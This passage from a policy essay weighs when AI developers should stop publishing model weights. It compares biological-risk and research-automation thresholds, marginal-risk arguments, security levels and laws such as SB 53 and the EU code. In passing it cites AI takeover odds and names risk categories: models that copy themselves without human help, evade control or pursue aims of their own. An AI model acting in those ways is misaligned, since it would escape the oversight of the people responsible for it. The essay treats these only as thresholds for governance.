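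Greenblatt still thinks such releases would probably do more good than harm. Open weights let researchers outside the companies study how to keep AI under control, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other AI causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. On those numbers, a release would need to cut the larger risk by only one part in 16,000 to offset a year of expected deaths from biology. If the larger risk were a hundred times smaller, the release would need to cut it by one part in 160, which is much less plausible for a single release. Greenblatt says he does not fully justify his view that the benefits outweigh the deaths.

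He thinks open weights would probably become bad once models make algorithmic progress about 1.5 times as fast, or can survive and copy themselves without human help. He thinks the same, with less certainty, of models that greatly speed up weapons research, which roughly matches the upper biological tier. His threshold for research automation is therefore lower than Anthropic's, which is a doubled pace of overall progress, and he would leave out only the lower biological tier.

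He does not campaign for releases at that tier. He calls them "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and wants companies to keep any promises they have made. He also says the benefits of release would shrink substantially if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models. Such access would provide much of what he values in open weights with less harm.

A different objection comes from danielms (2026), who also fears runaway AI research and works at a company that serves open models. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* argues that governments should stop frontier development and don't need to ban open weights to do so. It places the danger inside the leading companies' own laboratories, because those companies have both the chips and the better, unreleased models. This is a good argument about today's open models, but it gets weaker as open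 models improve, because some states and other companies also have plenty of chips.

A research threshold is also hard to use as a test. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's Critical level would come into effect too late, because seven months at five times the normal pace already amounts to about three years of normal progress. The post adds that self-improvement was the only category in which no outside group evaluated GPT-5.5. It proposes a halt once METR finds that a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person two months, with an independent body making the judgment.

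Developers can also change their thresholds. Mowshowitz expects a leading company to rewrite or ignore a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed it even if it hasn't. That flexibility has worked tolerably for closed models, but a developer that wants to publish weights has a reason to interpret its threshold in a way that allows publication.

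### Testing for several dangers at once

Anthropic opposes banning open-weight models as a category. It wants governments to require tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for hacking, biological and alignment risks, and to use the results to judge whether openness adds danger. A bad enough result in any one area could then stop a release.

Research automation is missing from that list, although Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that automated AI research alone could make all the other threats develop very quickly. The omission may reflect Amodei's greatest fear, an authoritarian government building models more powerful than America's. He thinks that danger is the same whether or not the weights are public.

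*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. It also finds that developers and countries have no commonly adopted standard for when to release advanced models openly.

If any serious danger is enough to block publication, nobody has to decide first whether a pandemic or runaway research is worse, but the rule is always as strict as its strictest threshold. If biology and research were the only two thresholds and precautionary labels counted, this rule would so far have led to the same decisions as the biology rule for the models OpenAI and Anthropic assessed. Adding a hacking threshold would block some models that pass the biology threshold. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Anthropic already considers the Chinese open model GLM-5.3 a major cyberattack risk because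 anyone can download and modify it.

### Marginal risk

If an equally dangerous model is already public, withholding another one protects nobody. OpenAI considered this before it published gpt-oss.

OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards for a similar reason, if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first confirm this rigorously, judge that relaxing would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and say publicly what it is doing. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's. An open release could hardly meet this last condition if the other company had published its weights too, because neither model would have safeguards outside the weights.

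Anthropic requires itself to report when its models pose significant risk, even if they add little to the risk from competitors' models. If it justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its models add little risk, while the risk from the industry as a whole is high, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it did to encourage regulation. Anthropic could still use a rival's carelessness as an excuse, but these duties make that harder.

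Marginal risk works badly as the only rule because each release can raise the baseline for the next. Suppose developers may publish any model that raises a novice's chance of making a weapon by up to a tenth over the best open model. Eight successive releases that each raise the chance by a tenth would all be allowed, but together they would more than double it (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1). Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises a release decision based on marginal risk for being tied to a moving target and made without outside oversight. Within weeks of that decision, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable tests.

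Fixing the baseline at a past date would stop this drift, but it would also make developers withhold models that add nothing to what people can already download. Marginal risk is more defensible as an exception to a fixed threshold. A developer could publish a model above the threshold only if someone showed that an existing open model, after equally thorough retraining, is at least as dangerous. The first developer to cross the threshold could not use this exception, because no such open model would exist yet.

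### Openness as a defence

In July 2026, more than a hundred companies, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier AI company to decline to sign.

The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are difficult to trace. It argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that many outside teams can find and fix flaws that a single company would miss. Closed models don't guarantee safety either, since people can steal or misuse them, and relying on a few of them would make each one a point of failure.

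The other half of the case is preventing a mass concentration of power, which Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, cited in *Media Monitor*, considers the clearest argument for open models. That argument is stronger for research automation than for biology, because keeping a company in check doesn't require giving more people help with pathogens.

The letter opposes "premature restrictions" and calls for protections tied to real and demonstrated harms, but it does not say that companies should publish every model regardless of what it can do. OpenAI, which signed the letter, says in its *AI policy window* that it will advocate for international standards on when AI development should slow or stop. Many of the other signatories sell chips, cloud services or products built on open models, so they have a commercial interest in openness, just as Anthropic has one in closed models.

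Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable only for a product that a company can withdraw. The argument that open models help defenders is also stronger for software flaws than for pathogens. A software company that uses an open model to find a flaw in its code can send out a repair within days, while a health ministry that learns of a new pathogen may need years to respond. The letter makes a good case for publishing most models, but not those that would substantially help someone start a pandemic.

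### What the security requirements imply

Companies' own security rules offer a way to compare the thresholds without estimating deaths or takeover risks. A framework that requires a company to protect a model's weights from theft cannot consistently let the company publish them, because publication would also give them to the people who might have stolen them.

The table compares what the frameworks require or recommend. The research institute RAND ranks protection of model weights from security level 1 (SL1) to SL5. SL4 is meant to stop most operations by the most capable states. Anthropic's 2026 row contains its recommendations for the whole industry.

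| Framework | Lower biological tier | Upper biological tier | Research automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | ASL-3 security, against non-state thieves | ASL-4 security expected | Lower level: ASL-3 security. Upper level: at least ASL-4, against state thieves |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Roughly SL4 | Roughly SL4 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High security controls | No further development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards | Lower level: High security controls. Upper level: no further development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards |
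| Google DeepMind, 2025 | SL2 | No separate tier | Acceleration: SL3. Automation: SL4 |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both ask for stronger security at their upper research levels than at the lower biological tier, which supports the view that a leak of a research-automating model would be worse. But even the weakest protection in the table rules out a public download, so publication stops at whichever threshold a model reaches first, biological or research.

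Anthropic's lower research level added no security in practice, because the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required ASL-3 security at that level and the company had already put it in place for biology. The level did require Anthropic to show that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing aims of their own. For a model with no dangerous biological ability, the research level would have triggered ASL-3 security by itself. Anthropic also aimed to be close to ASL-3 security by the time a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, which is far less than fully automating a junior researcher's work.

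OpenAI requires both security and safeguards against misuse for models that reach its High level in biology, but lists only security for those that reach High in AI research. Publishing the weights of a model that was High only in AI research would therefore remove the one specific safeguard OpenAI requires for that danger.

The argument has limits. Unlike theft, which gives a model to one group in secret, publication also gives it to defenders and to researchers who might find its faults. That could justify publication where defenders gain more than attackers. Anthropic considered this in 2025 and saw "no clear reason" to expect an offsetting improvement in defences at the lower biological tier. A company may also guard weights for reasons unrelated to misuse, such as preventing tampering or protecting trade secrets, and those reasons don't count against a deliberate release.

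Anthropic recommends that developers who accept a credible industry-wide safety regime should not have to guard their weights against one another. That would allow a middle course between secrecy and publication, in which companies share a research-automating model only among themselves. This would spread power somewhat. Clymer and colleagues recommend protection against very well-resourced attackers, and against the AI systems themselves, before models can rapidly become capable of causing a catastrophe.

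### Applying the rules to past models

The next table shows whether each rule would have allowed each model's release. Only gpt-oss was a real candidate for publication. The research column follows each company's assessment of its model, and the table leaves out hacking. The last row is a hypothetical model whose developer has removed hazardous biology from the training data and confirmed that retraining does not easily restore the knowledge.

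| Model | Biology binds, precautionary labels count | Biology binds, only findings count | Research automation binds | Whichever is first, precautionary labels count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | No | No | Yes | No |
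| Filtered biology, research threshold reached | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The biology rule's effect depends heavily on the standard of proof. If precautionary labels count, it would have stopped ChatGPT agent in July 2025. If only findings count, the first model in the table it would have stopped is Claude Mythos 5.1, more than a year later.

A research automation threshold alone would not have barred publication of GPT-6 Astra's weights, even though OpenAI had found the model to be at the Critical level for hacking. A rule based mainly on research automation therefore needs a separate limit for hacking at least.

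The rule also depends heavily on where the research threshold lies. By the method Cotra used to estimate the pace of progress, algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast requires researchers to work about 2.25 times as fast (1.5² = 2.25). Anthropic's staff estimated their own speedup at 2 times in February 2026 and 4 times in March, though they probably overestimate their gains. If they were roughly right, Anthropic's models passed Greenblatt's threshold that spring, months before the company declared its own threshold met. Open models trail by about four to eight months, so one of them may reach Greenblatt's threshold around the end of 2026.

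Claude Mythos 5.2 would have caused a dispute even under Anthropic's own threshold, because Anthropic's verdict on the model differed from its declaration about the company a day later. A release rule should follow the verdict on the model, since people would be downloading the model, but a declaration about the company is a good reason to retest the model before publishing its weights.

The filtered model in the last row reverses the usual order. It could not readily help a novice with a known pathogen, but it could do much of the work of building other models, including one trained on the biology data its developer filtered out. The biology rule would allow its release, and someone with enough chips could then use it to build a model that has the hazard. Greenblatt guesses that filtering might cut the biological risk from open models by a factor of two or three, which by his figures would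 still leave about 33,000 to 50,000 expected deaths a year. A developer that relies on filtering therefore needs a research threshold more than other developers do.

### Laws and codes

Companies sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It lists automating AI research as an ability that can contribute to these risks, but sets no threshold for it. Companies that sign have to judge a model's risks acceptable before they put it on the market, whether its weights are open or closed.

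The code does have separate security rules for open weights. A company must protect a model's weights only until it publishes them, and it need not protect them at all if a more capable model is already available for download. The second rule is based on marginal risk. The first allows publication to end the duty of protection, so the decision whether to publish depends on the code's general risk assessment. The AI Act itself exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

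California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and report on each new frontier model when they deploy it. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with biological weapons, certain attacks and crimes that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade control. It doesn't include automated research. An open release counts as deployment because it makes the model available for others to copy and modify. The law's provision on protecting weights covers only unreleased ones. SB 53 doesn't forbid publishing weights at either threshold, but if a company wrote a release rule into its framework, the law would require it to follow that rule until it changed the framework.

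The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which danielms supports, would pause advanced AI development but has not become law. Representative Greg Casar, who introduced it with Senator Bernie Sanders, has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, the magazine Reason reported in November 2026. Such a ban would come closest to making research automation a binding threshold, but it would restrict development rather than publication. If it worked, developers would rarely have a self-improving model to publish.

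The US government has considered rules specifically for weights. *Policy Approaches*, by NTIA, the agency that advises the president on telecommunications, discusses staged release and government approval of a model's licence before its weights are published. It also records the argument that restricting models trained on biological data could make weapons harder to build. In *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, Sophie outlines further measures, most of which would apply only if the government concluded that open models posed an unacceptable risk.

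Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* goes further, arguing for outlawing open models that fail a safety assessment. Most American users get open models from the platform Hugging Face or from large cloud companies, which are subject to US law. A ban would not apply to companies and servers abroad, so the article also calls for cooperation with China. The ban would also do little against an attacker who already has a copy.

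China, whose companies publish the strongest open models, has not settled its own rule for releasing weights. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness and open source, but also for security and controllability (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Webster reads this as the government's usual insistence on having both, and as a sign that it has not yet decided how to balance them for open weights.
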